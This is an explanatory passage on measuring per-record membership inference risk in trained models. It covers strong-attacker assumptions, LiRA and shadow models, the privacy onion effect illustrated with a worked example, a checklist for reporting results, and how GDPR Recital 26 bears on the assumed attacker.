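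When measuring the risk to one person, assuming a strong attacker seems the better default. A released model can stay in circulation for years while attacks improve, and the person bears the harm of any underestimate. The computation an attack needs also protects people less than the critical review implies. The review classes any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost, yet a single consumer graphics card trained 256 small image models in little more than a day. The objection that strong attacks need too much computation is much stronger for large language models.

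The training recipe is a property of the model rather than the attacker. If the developer used augmentation and pretraining, shadow models trained without them would exaggerate the risk, however strong the attacker. Jebreel and colleagues also note that LiRA may remain effective against carefully trained models, for example when data are scarce, classes are unbalanced or attackers have access to the model's internals. Medical data on rare diseases are often both scarce and unbalanced.

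### Removing exposed records exposes others

Dorseuil and colleagues warn against deleting the exposed records and retraining, because this often exposes records that were previously safe. Carlini and other researchers named this the privacy onion effect in 2022, since removing one layer of exposed records reveals another.

It happens because a record's exposure depends on the rest of the data. Suppose a line through the origin, fitted to ordinary records whose squared x values sum to 100, has a slope of 0.5. Two unusual records both have x = 10 and y = 8, where the line would predict 5. The developer publishes the slope with normal noise of standard deviation 0.05, and the attacker knows all the other records.

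| Data set | Slope with the record | Slope without it | Separation d | Best ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unusual records present | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1 | 69% |
| One of them deleted | 0.65 | 0.50 | 3 | 93% |

While both records are present, each partly hides the other, so deleting one triples the separation of the one that remains. In a large data set, the same can happen to a group, such as the few patients with a rare condition who remain after others withdraw.

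Deletion can still make sense when a person asks for it or a record is wrong, but the developer then has to measure the remaining records again on newly trained models. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest using lists of exposed records to choose canaries or to adapt the privacy protection of individual records during training.

### What to report

A reader can judge a per-record figure only if the evaluator states how it came about. A useful report covers these points:

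1. **What varied.** State whether the other records, the starting weights and the data order changed between runs, and whether the figure describes one record or an average.
2. **Training.** Give the accuracy and loss on training and test data, the measures against overfitting and any pretraining. Confirm that the shadow models used the same recipe.
3. **Attack.** Name each attack, the number of IN and OUT models, and whether the spreads are separate or shared.
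4. **Thresholds.** Say whether they came from shadow models or from the target, and give the actual FPR as well as the intended one.
5. **Rates.** Report the ASR or AUC together with the TPR at the lowest FPR that the number of models supports. Include confidence intervals, and compare counted rates with those from the formulas.
6. **Precision.** Calculate it for several values of π, such as 50%, 10% and 1%.
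7. **Repetition.** Measure the top records again on fresh models, and report how much the two rankings overlap.
8. **Corrections.** Say whether the figures include a correction for drawing all training sets from one pool.
9. **Computation.** Give the hours and hardware, since they indicate who could carry out the attack.

For record A, the core of such a report might read: "We ran LiRA with 100 IN and 100 OUT models. The attack success rate was 84% (95% interval 80% to 88%), and the true positive rate was 37% (25% to 51%) at a 1% false positive rate. At that threshold, precision is 81% if one candidate in ten is a member and 27% if one in 100 is."

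Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, disclosure risk depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* describes the TPR at a low FPR as consistent with this standard, citing the European Data Protection Board (2024), and with recent guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (2025). The UK office also regards membership inference as a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data, according to the critical review. Under the GDPR standard, the attacker's assumed knowledge and computation matter as much as the success rate.
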